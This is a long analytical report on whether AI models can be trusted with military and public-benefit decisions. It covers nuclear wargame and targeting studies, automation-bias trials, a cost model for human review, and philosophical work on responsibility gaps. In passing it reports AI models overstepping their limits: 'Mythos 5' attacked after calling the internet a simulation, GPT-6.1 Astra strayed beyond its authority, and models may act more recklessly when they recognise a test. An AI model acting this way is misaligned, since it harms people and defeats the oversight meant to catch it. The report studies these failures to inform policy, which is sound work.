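Researchers test these models in simulated wars because testing them in real ones would be irresponsible. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and privately chose an action, from options that ranged from total surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of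 the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

In Payne's tests, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, which may explain part of the difference.

Models reached all-out nuclear war three times, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents raised its choice to the maximum. The games also had winners and losers, and a human player who knew that nobody would die might refuse to concede too.

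*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, found far less use of nuclear weapons. It asked eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording and repeating every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In questions about escalating a crisis, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although nuclear threats made up between 8% and 22% of each model's answers.

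The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Some models were also sensitive to wording. Sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points. An adviser could exploit this sensitivity to get a particular recommendation.

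Some of the inconsistency probably comes from the researchers' settings, which left randomness in the models' output that a deployer could reduce. But a consistent model isn't necessarily restrained. Gemini, which gave the most consistent answers on escalation, also chose nuclear use most often.

An experiment on targeting comes closer to the weapons Amodei described. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which are all now old models. In each simulation, six copies of one model each ran a country for 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. Gemini hit at least one purely civilian target in 17% of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 67%. Expected civilian deaths per strike on a civilian or dual-use target rose from 16.5 in the early turns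 to 27.7 in the late ones.

The errors in these results were also clustered. Gemini made 27 civilian strikes in 30 simulations, an average of 0.9 per simulation, but all of them happened in five simulations. If the strikes had been independent, about 18 simulations would have contained at least one. Perhaps an attack on one city provoked others in return.

These experiments cannot show how often a model would do the same in a real war. Half of Drinkall's options were military actions, which may have encouraged aggression. The multiple-choice format used by Jensen and colleagues left out sensible options such as asking for more information. When they let models reject all the choices on a sample of escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time. The researchers tested general-purpose models, whereas an army would add its own instructions, data and tools. Models may also behave more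 recklessly because they recognise that they are in a game, much as Mythos 5 justified its attack by calling the internet a simulation. The experiments show more convincingly that behaviour changes sharply with the set-up than that any particular error rate is too high.

### People err too, and some machines already fire

The experiments also lack a human baseline, and people make terrible mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. They believed that a fighter was descending to attack them, although the ship's system had recorded the aircraft as climbing. The crew were highly trained, yet they explained away good evidence much as Mythos 5 did. If a model would make such mistakes less often, requiring a person to decide would lead to more deaths.

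*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) makes a positive case for using models in strategic decisions, arguing that they can take in more data than people, process it faster, and generate ideas without human bias or emotion. The claim about bias is optimistic, since models learn from human writing, but a model does not get tired or frightened. However, in an earlier wargame about a crisis between the United States and China, models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, according to Payne's summary.

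The fair comparison is between the model and the people who would otherwise decide, given the same time pressure and information. When people supervise the model, the comparison also depends on how many of its errors they catch.

Models have also improved quickly. Early on, the best net score on AA-Omniscience was 13, and only four of 40 models scored above zero, according to The Decoder. The best score is now 67, even though Artificial Analysis has removed questions that had become too easy. Amodei was describing the models of February 2026, and the crisis and targeting experiments used models that are now outdated. A refusal based on today's error rates therefore needs regular review. But GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority, so developers cannot assume that each new model will be safer to leave unsupervised.

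Militaries already use machines that fire without a person approving each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically. The missile may be only seconds away, so a crew that had to approve each burst might fire too late. This is a good argument against any rule that a machine must never fire by itself.

Phalanx is a weaker argument for giving the same freedom to a frontier model, because the gun's job is narrow. It hits fast objects heading for the ship. Engineers can test that job repeatedly, and the crew decides when to switch the gun to automatic. A general-purpose model choosing targets in a town would have to distinguish a rifle from a crutch, or a retreating soldier from one who is surrendering, in scenes that no test had included. There might be a case for letting a frontier model act alone in a job as limited as the gun's, but a simpler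 system would probably do that job better.

### What test result would be good enough?

Amodei does not say in his statement what test result would change Anthropic's position, and no other leading developer seems to have published one for unsupervised use. OpenAI had a bar that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, but it was for releasing the model, not for letting it work unsupervised. Jensen and colleagues also do not establish what level of consistency would be acceptable. This is a real weakness in the developers' case, because a government can't plan around "not reliable enough" without knowing how reliable is enough, and it may reasonably suspect that the standard will keep changing.

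A useful reliability threshold would specify the task and the conditions, and compare the model with trained people on the same cases. It would count errors such as a wrongful strike or a wrongly refused benefit separately from spelling mistakes. Meeting the threshold would answer the technical objection, but not the moral objections to leaving such decisions to a machine.

Showing that a model is reliable enough to act alone would take a lot of testing. If a system passes n independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, so showing a rate below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. A benefits agency could run a test of roughly this size, because it has millions of old claims and could ask experienced officials to decide a sample again. An army has no comparable archive of decoys, ambushes and attempted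 surrenders to test a system on.

The trials would also have to resemble the situations the system will encounter. In July Anthropic found six harmful runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A tester who picked 3,000 of those runs at random would have had an 88% chance of finding no harmful ones. But when the company recreated the kind of situation Mythos 5 had been in, the model did serious harm about 80% of the time. The average was low because that situation rarely came up, and an enemy who discovered it would create it often.

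## Do human reviewers catch the mistakes?

Rules that require human review depend on the reviewer noticing when the model is wrong. In experiments, people usually catch some of a model's errors, but they often miss more than half, and they also overturn some correct answers. The results vary a lot with how the review works, so two offices that both use human review may get very different protection from it.

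### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. A benefits official commits the first kind if she refuses a claim on the model's recommendation even though the consultant wrote, in the file in front of her, that the claimant "cannot stand". If she never opens the file because the software left it off her list, that is an error of omission.

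According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow incorrect AI advice because they overlook signs of an error or think the system's judgment is better than their own, and a preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this. The shortcut is often sensible. If a model is right 98 times out of 100, a reviewer who always agrees with it will be right just as often with far less work, but her review will add nothing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as the output gets harder to check. Those are often the cases in which an office most wants a second opinion.

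Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only watch a machine get too little practice to take over from it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) saw signs of this at four Polish endoscopy centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. Working without the AI, doctors there found growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients may explain part of the fall.

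In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI system's estimate and could revise their own. Bad advice moved them from the right side of a 25% threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and good advice did the opposite in another 29. Time pressure, the usual explanation for rubber-stamping, did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. However, these experts had already made their own estimates, while a hurried official who starts from the model's recommendation may never form an opinion of her own.

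### Approving an agent's actions

Reviewing an AI agent can mean approving hundreds of small actions a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, originally asked for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show how well users catch dangerous ones. In a controlled test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and partway through each session it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They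 caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. It rarely blocks harmless ones in real use, with a false alarm rate of about 0.4% according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Anthropic has an interest in this result, because an agent is more useful to customers if it doesn't keep stopping. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where deleting a database would have had no consequences for them. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many mistakes, they would miss more than half.

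In August 2026 Anthropic replaced human approval with the classifier as the default for most Claude Code subscribers. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its usage policy still relies on human reviewers for decisions about loans and benefits. These positions are compatible if people review a loan refusal more carefully than one command among dozens in an afternoon. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not published a similar test of loan officers.

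Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude presents a plan for approval, they reject it 39% of the time. Some will have preferred another approach, so the rate doesn't measure how many errors they catch. But it suggests that a developer should ask for one decision the user can understand, such as whether to move a customer database to a new server, instead of sixty decisions about the commands involved.

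### Doctors and caseworkers who receive bad advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Statistical adjustment widened the gap to 14 points. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically.

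The 14 points are an average over all six cases. If the faulty advice did not lower scores in the three cases without errors, it lowered them by an average of about 28 points in the other three. The trial had no group without AI, so it does not show whether doctors did worse with an unreliable assistant than with none.

Experience helps reviewers catch mistakes, but they still miss many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

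Doctors also miss errors in routine paperwork. The PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care doctors to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Three-quarters of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

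Citations can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the AI's citations seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

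Those last numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign convincing citations at random, so some wrong answers may have had them because the questions were difficult. Still, the result is a reason for caution about a common remedy, asking the model to cite its sources. If an agency asks its model to cite the medical records, the citations will help officials who check the passages properly, but they may also make the model's misreading of a passage more convincing.

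*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most resembles the benefits office. The researchers gave 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamp rules to 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They randomly assigned some caseworkers to work alone and the rest to see suggestions from a simulated chatbot, whose accuracy they varied from 53% to 100%. Caseworkers working alone got 49% of the questions right. Those with the least accurate chatbots scored 8 percentage points higher, and those with the most accurate scored 27 points higher.

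On easy questions, a wrong suggestion from the chatbot cut the caseworkers' accuracy by two-thirds. They also rejected a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still got 35% wrong. The researchers call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau". A supervisor can therefore trust a model too much on one question and too little on the next, and telling her to be more sceptical would address only the excess trust.

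### Does a reviewer improve on the model?

Most trials of AI assistance measure whether professionals do better with a model than without one. Evaluating a supervision rule instead requires comparing a model with a reviewer to the same model acting alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, where g is the difference in standard deviations), but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when people were better at the task than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

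In one of these experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People classifying photographs of birds got 81% right alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone and 69% with the AI, four points below the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust their own judgment.

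This is awkward for supervision, because better models will outperform reviewers at more tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar result in a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. Doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but doctors with AI were not clearly more accurate than the AI alone.

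The meta-analysis is not conclusive. Its experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models, and their results varied greatly. Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, so a reviewer who introduces ten trivial errors and prevents one death makes the system less accurate, even though most hospitals would want to keep her.

### Identifying aircraft

There is less evidence from military uses, although the stakes are higher. In 2003, Patriot air defence missiles killed three people in two accidents in which the system's automated tracking and identification failed. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents to both machine and human failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

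Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. After five practice rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still being tested and trained.

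Participants who received advice changed their answer 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. If the same holds for soldiers, a one-day introduction to AI might make them trust the system more without teaching them when it fails.

These figures measure how much people rely on advice rather than automation bias, because changing an answer was the right decision when the advice was correct. The participants were also members of the public. Horowitz and Kahn argue that this matters little because fairly junior personnel would do the job in practice, but a trained crew has had more than five practice rounds. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) examines Army and Navy air defence alongside accidents involving Tesla, Boeing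 and Airbus, and recommends changes to training, design and organisational procedures.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can help bad systems survive if reviewers miss many errors. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), his survey of 41 policies, finds that they rely on oversight that, on the evidence, people mostly can't provide. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms and create a false sense of security.

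Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that wrongly refuses 5% of claimants. If nobody reviewed the system's decisions, the agency would have to defend the system. Adding a reviewer lets the agency tell critics that an official makes every decision, while the vendor says that its product only gives advice. The official takes the blame for errors she had three minutes to find, and nobody has to explain why the agency bought the system.

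Reviewers may also add their own errors. In *Human AI interactions in public sector decision making*, participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but they were more willing to follow its advice when that advice matched ethnic stereotypes. Such reviewers would correct some of the system's mistakes but let discriminatory ones through.

Green proposes that institutions oversee algorithms instead of relying on individual reviewers. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight will work. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The drawback is that claimants would meanwhile depend on unaided officials, who also make mistakes. The Los Angeles caseworkers got about half of their difficult questions wrong without help.

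The main reply to Green is that some reviewers do catch errors. Staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a tool that scored the risk to each child, and for a time a fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were more likely to override the tool when its score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with what the caller said and with the family's records.

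This reply does not really refute Green, who would accept human oversight if an agency had evidence that it worked. The two sides disagree mostly about who has to prove that it works. Anthropic and OpenAI require customers to have a reviewer in sensitive areas, but neither requires evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes.

### Designs that help

Doctors are good at catching mistakes in speech-recognition notes. According to *For the record*, a review of research on clinical documentation, human review cut clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctor has usually just had the conversation the note describes, so a wrong drug name is easy to notice. Missing information is harder to spot because nothing on the page looks wrong.

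Warnings about particular cases also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors trained in AI to diagnose six cases with or without such warnings. Three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained serious errors. The warnings showed ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, calculated from three other models' judgments. Doctors who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial does not show which part of the warning helped, and the traffic light would fail if all the models made the same mistake.

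Reviewers can also decide before they see the model's answer. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but does not eliminate it, since the physicians in the dermatology experiment answered first and still abandoned correct answers. It also requires the reviewer to do the whole job herself, so an agency might reserve it for refusals or a random sample of cases.

Combining independent judgments may work better than having one person check another's. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because people and models tended to make different errors. A reviewer who starts from the model's answer is likely to lose some of that independence.

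Explanations are a popular remedy, but they have a poor record. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference on average. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not prevent this. Explanations seem to help mainly when checking the answer is easier than working it out. For example, a page number helps an official find the sentence about standing, but a paragraph on why the model rated the claimant's account as doubtful gives her little to check.

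Explanations may work better when reviewers find out whether they were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 studies in the meta-analysis and finds that only ten told participants the correct answers. In studies that gave explanations without this feedback, humans working with AI did clearly worse than the better of human or AI alone (g = −0.31). In studies that gave both, they tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could be responsible.

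Feedback is hard to arrange in a benefits office, because an official rarely learns that she wrongly refused someone who never appealed. The agency could plant files with known errors among the real ones and tell her afterwards which errors she missed. Airports already do this with security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Planting files would also let the agency measure how many errors its reviewers catch, as Green asks.

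### When is review worth its cost?

A simple model shows how these findings fit together. Suppose a benefits agency is deciding whether an official should review every refusal that its AI system recommends. Let p be the share of those refusals that are wrong, and H the harm from a wrongful refusal. The official catches a share d of the errors. She also wrongly overturns a share f of the correct refusals, which causes harm h each time because the agency pays someone who does not qualify. Each review costs c. Review pays when

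pdH > (1 − p)fh + c

The left side is the average harm the official prevents per case. The right side is the harm she adds plus the cost of her time.

Suppose a wrongful refusal does $100,000 of harm and a wrongful payment does $5,000. The official catches 60% of wrongful refusals, overturns 3% of correct ones, and costs $20 per case (20 minutes at $60 an hour). If 2% of refusals are wrong, she prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $100,000 = $1,200 of harm per case. She adds 0.98 × 0.03 × $5,000 = $147 of harm and costs $20, so review is clearly worthwhile. If only 0.2% of refusals are wrong, she prevents $120 of harm but adds about $150 and costs $20, so the agency would do better without her. Review is worthwhile only if more than about 0.28% of refusals are wrong.

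| Wrong refusals (p) | Errors caught (d) | Correct refusals overturned (f) | Harm prevented per case | Harm added plus cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 3% | $1,200 | $167 | Yes |
| 0.2% | 60% | 3% | $120 | $170 | No |
| 2% | 13.6% | 3% | $272 | $167 | Yes |
| 1% | 13.6% | 3% | $136 | $169 | No |
| 2% | 60% | 35% | $1,200 | $1,735 | No |

If a wrongful refusal does enough harm, an official who caught only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, would be worth employing even when only 2% of refusals were wrong. But an official who caught 60% of errors would do more harm than good if she overturned correct refusals as often as the Los Angeles caseworkers got hard questions wrong with a perfect chatbot. That comparison is rough, since the caseworkers could not look anything up, but it shows why an agency should measure how often reviewers overturn correct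 decisions (f) as well as the share of errors they catch (d).

The official's time accounts for only $20 of the $167 in the first row. Cutting each review from 20 minutes to three would save $17, but if she then caught 50% of the errors instead of 60%, the extra harm would be $200 per case.

The model also supports Anthropic's waiver for favourable decisions. If the official reviewed grants instead of refusals, with the same percentages, catching a wrongful grant would prevent only $5,000 of harm, while overturning a correct one would cause $100,000. Her review would prevent an average of $60 of harm per case and cause $2,940.

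### Why the catch rate may fall as models improve

The calculation treats p and d as independent, but d will probably fall as the model gets better. Reviewers who rarely find errors have less reason to keep looking. Developers also tend to fix the obvious errors first, so the ones that remain are harder to spot. And the official gets less practice at deciding claims herself.

If d falls in proportion to p, the benefit of review falls with the square of the error rate. Halving the model's errors from 2% to 1% while d falls from 60% to 30% cuts the harm prevented from $1,200 to $300. That is still more than the review costs, but halving both again cuts the harm prevented to $75, which is less than the cost. Planted errors could slow the decline in d, since the official would then find something wrong every day however good the model was.

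The model also adds up harms without accounting for who bears them, although the agency's savings do not help a claimant who loses her home. It leaves out the value of having a person who can explain a refusal and answer for it. It also assumes that the agency must review every case or none, but the agency could review only the doubtful ones if the system can identify them.

Correlated failures are probably the most important omission. Suppose a hospital changes its medical form, and the AI system misreads it and wrongly refuses 1,000 people in a week. The average error rate over the year might still be below the threshold for reviewing every case. But if an official checked one refusal in 50, she would see about 20 of the 1,000. Even if she caught only 13.6% of errors, she would have about a 95% chance of noticing at least one, and could then have the others reopened. This assumes that missing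 one error doesn't make her more likely to miss the next. If she misreads the new form in the same way as the system, she may approve all 20.

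## What moral reasons are given for keeping a person responsible?

Some reasons for human supervision do not depend on how many errors the supervisor catches. A family may want to know who decided to bomb their house, and citizens may feel safer if soldiers can refuse an order to shoot at a crowd. Philosophers developed most of these arguments while debating autonomous weapons, but several also apply to decisions to refuse someone a benefit.

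### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap opens when a machine causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would create such gaps. He held that responsibility requires control, and that control requires a person to know the relevant facts and have a choice. Somebody has this control over an ordinary machine. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator is responsible for using it that way, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. But a machine that keeps learning in use may cause harm that neither of them could have predicted, in which case nobody had enough control to be responsible.

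One of his examples is a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

Matthias also considered human review, using the example of a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. He dismissed the idea of having an expert check each diagnosis, because nobody would need the machine if an expert were there. He wanted to keep such machines and have morality and law adapt to them.

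Frontier models differ a little from his lifts because their weights usually stay fixed while customers use them. But no programmer wrote the rules they follow, and nobody can say in advance what they will do with every possible document, so much of the unpredictability remains.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow turned the problem into an argument against autonomous weapons. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. The system may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom to try instead. His argument runs roughly as follows:

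1. An army may use a weapon only if it is fair to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. It is unfair to blame the programmers, because an autonomous system can make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged.
3. It is unfair to blame the commander, because the weapon chose the target.
4. It makes no sense to blame the machine, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
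5. Therefore armies may not use such weapons.

Sparrow thinks that respect for the enemy requires someone to be responsible for killing them. An army that kills people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", in his view, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but understand too little to deserve punishment. An army could rule that the commanding officer takes the blame, but then it might punish her for something she did not control.

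### Commanders, engineers and inspectors

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think the comparison with child soldiers supports the opposite conclusion. Joseph Kony's militia, the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them, and Kony is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed. Giving a weapon to someone who is not competent to use it is negligent, and negligent people are responsible for the results. A general who deploys a machine that is not competent to choose targets would be responsible for the same reason.

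For more ordinary failures, they use the example of a bridge. If a seven-ton truck crosses a bridge with a five-ton limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is to blame. If the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys the bridge, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere. Similarly, regulators could decide how reliably a weapon must avoid civilians, engineers would have to meet that standard, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in the conditions it was designed for.

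Some wrongful deaths would still leave nobody to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this only if the weapons put enemy civilians at less risk than a human army would, and the risk is as low as technologically feasible.

Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons that met their conditions would not be unfair, even though the attacking country's soldiers would escape all danger while the other side's civilians would not. They compare two policies for a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but it would sacrifice some people for others by raising the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. The other would cut the expected deaths to 10 by removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest, which benefits some people more than others but harms no one. They think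 the weapons would be like the second policy.

This is a good reply for failures that people can foresee. A commander who launches 1,000 drones and expects about ten of them to attack the wrong target can hardly say that those attacks had nothing to do with her. Sparrow's first premise remains in dispute. He accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, but he does not accept a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible. Simpson and Müller think making civilians safer matters more.

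Responsibility is also hard to assign in practice. A weapon built on a frontier model involves the developer, a contractor that adds sensors and software, the officials who approve it and the officers who use it, and each can blame the others. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, writes that "if everyone is responsible, in effect no one is." An army could have a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This would be fairer to her than blaming her afterwards, and the victims' relatives would know who was responsible, though she might be unable to tell them why the weapon hit a particular house.

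### The supervisor who takes the blame

Putting a person in the loop can close the responsibility gap unfairly. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" protects the technology instead, because the nearest person takes the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent.

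The disability official with three minutes per file could easily end up in this position, since her name is on every refusal letter. Anthropic's usage policy does little to prevent this, because it makes the reviewer responsible without guaranteeing her enough time to check.

*On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) raises a similar worry about soldiers. A poorly trained person who must rapidly approve targets from a list on a screen may be "no better than an automaton". Asaro puts much of the blame on whoever designed the job, and he calls it unethical to deliberately design a system in which nobody can act responsibly. The responsibility argument is therefore a reason to have supervisors with enough information, competence, time and authority. If an official lacks these, the agency wrongs the official as well as the claimant.

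### Meaningful human control

Sparrow thought that requiring a person to approve each attack would solve his problem only for a while, because combat would become too fast and enemies would jam the radio links between weapons and their supervisors. He also pointed out that approval does not fully solve it even now. A fighter pilot may decide to fire because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile, and somebody still has to answer for the marking.

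Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, describe a kind of control that does not require approving each attack. Diplomats and campaigners had adopted "meaningful human control" as a standard without agreeing on what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions, both of them necessary:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts that matter to those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if these had been different.
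- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do, and also to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects.

Suppose a commander sends a drone into a marked area for two hours to destroy radar stations. She also wants to spare civilians. But every radar station in the drone's training photographs stood in a bare, fenced clearing, and the drone has learned to look for clearings. It destroys three radar stations and hits nothing else. It still fails the tracking condition, because it would have attacked a fenced school playground if the area had contained one. This error is realistic. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was checking for snow in the background.

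Suppose the drone's engineers know about the clearings but assume that the commander will keep it away from towns, and don't feel responsible for how she uses it. The commander accepts that she will answer for the attack, but she wrongly thinks the drone recognises antennas. The tracing condition requires one person who both understands the drone and feels responsible for its use. No one here does both, so there is a responsibility gap, even though everyone meant well.

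The army could fix this without having a person approve each strike, by training the commander properly and sending the drone only to a desert with no playgrounds. Here Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Asaro, who wants a considered human decision for every use of lethal force. But they do not think control in advance is easy. They cite a former war crimes prosecutor's list of what a general would have to consider before deployment, including whether the weapon can operate within the law in that particular place, whether her staff can switch it off immediately, and whether the enemy could take control of it.

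An attack can be wrong even when a person has full control of the weapon. A commander might, for example, knowingly use a crude weapon for an unlawful attack. The commander's control would at least make it clear whom to prosecute.

This account's main weakness is that people can disagree about whose reasons count and how reliably a system must respond to them. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that the concept remains vague and contested in law. Two armies could use the same drone and both claim to control it. But the conditions exclude some arrangements, such as the official with three minutes per file. They would probably also exclude a weapon run by a current frontier model in a crowded town, because nobody could say with much confidence which features of a scene it was responding to, so nobody could understand its limits.

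### Should a machine decide that someone dies?

Heyns, a former United Nations investigator on unlawful killings, divides the debate about autonomous weapons into two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is whether machines can choose targets as lawfully as people do. Heyns argues that machines should not make that choice even if they can.

Asaro's argument starts from the right not to be killed arbitrarily. He argues that a killing is arbitrary unless someone has considered whether it is necessary. Machines cannot do this in the relevant sense, because they do not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one. So a killing that only a machine decided on is arbitrary, even if the victim was an enemy soldier the army could legally kill. Asaro adds that people have no authority to kill without thinking about it, so they cannot give a machine that authority.

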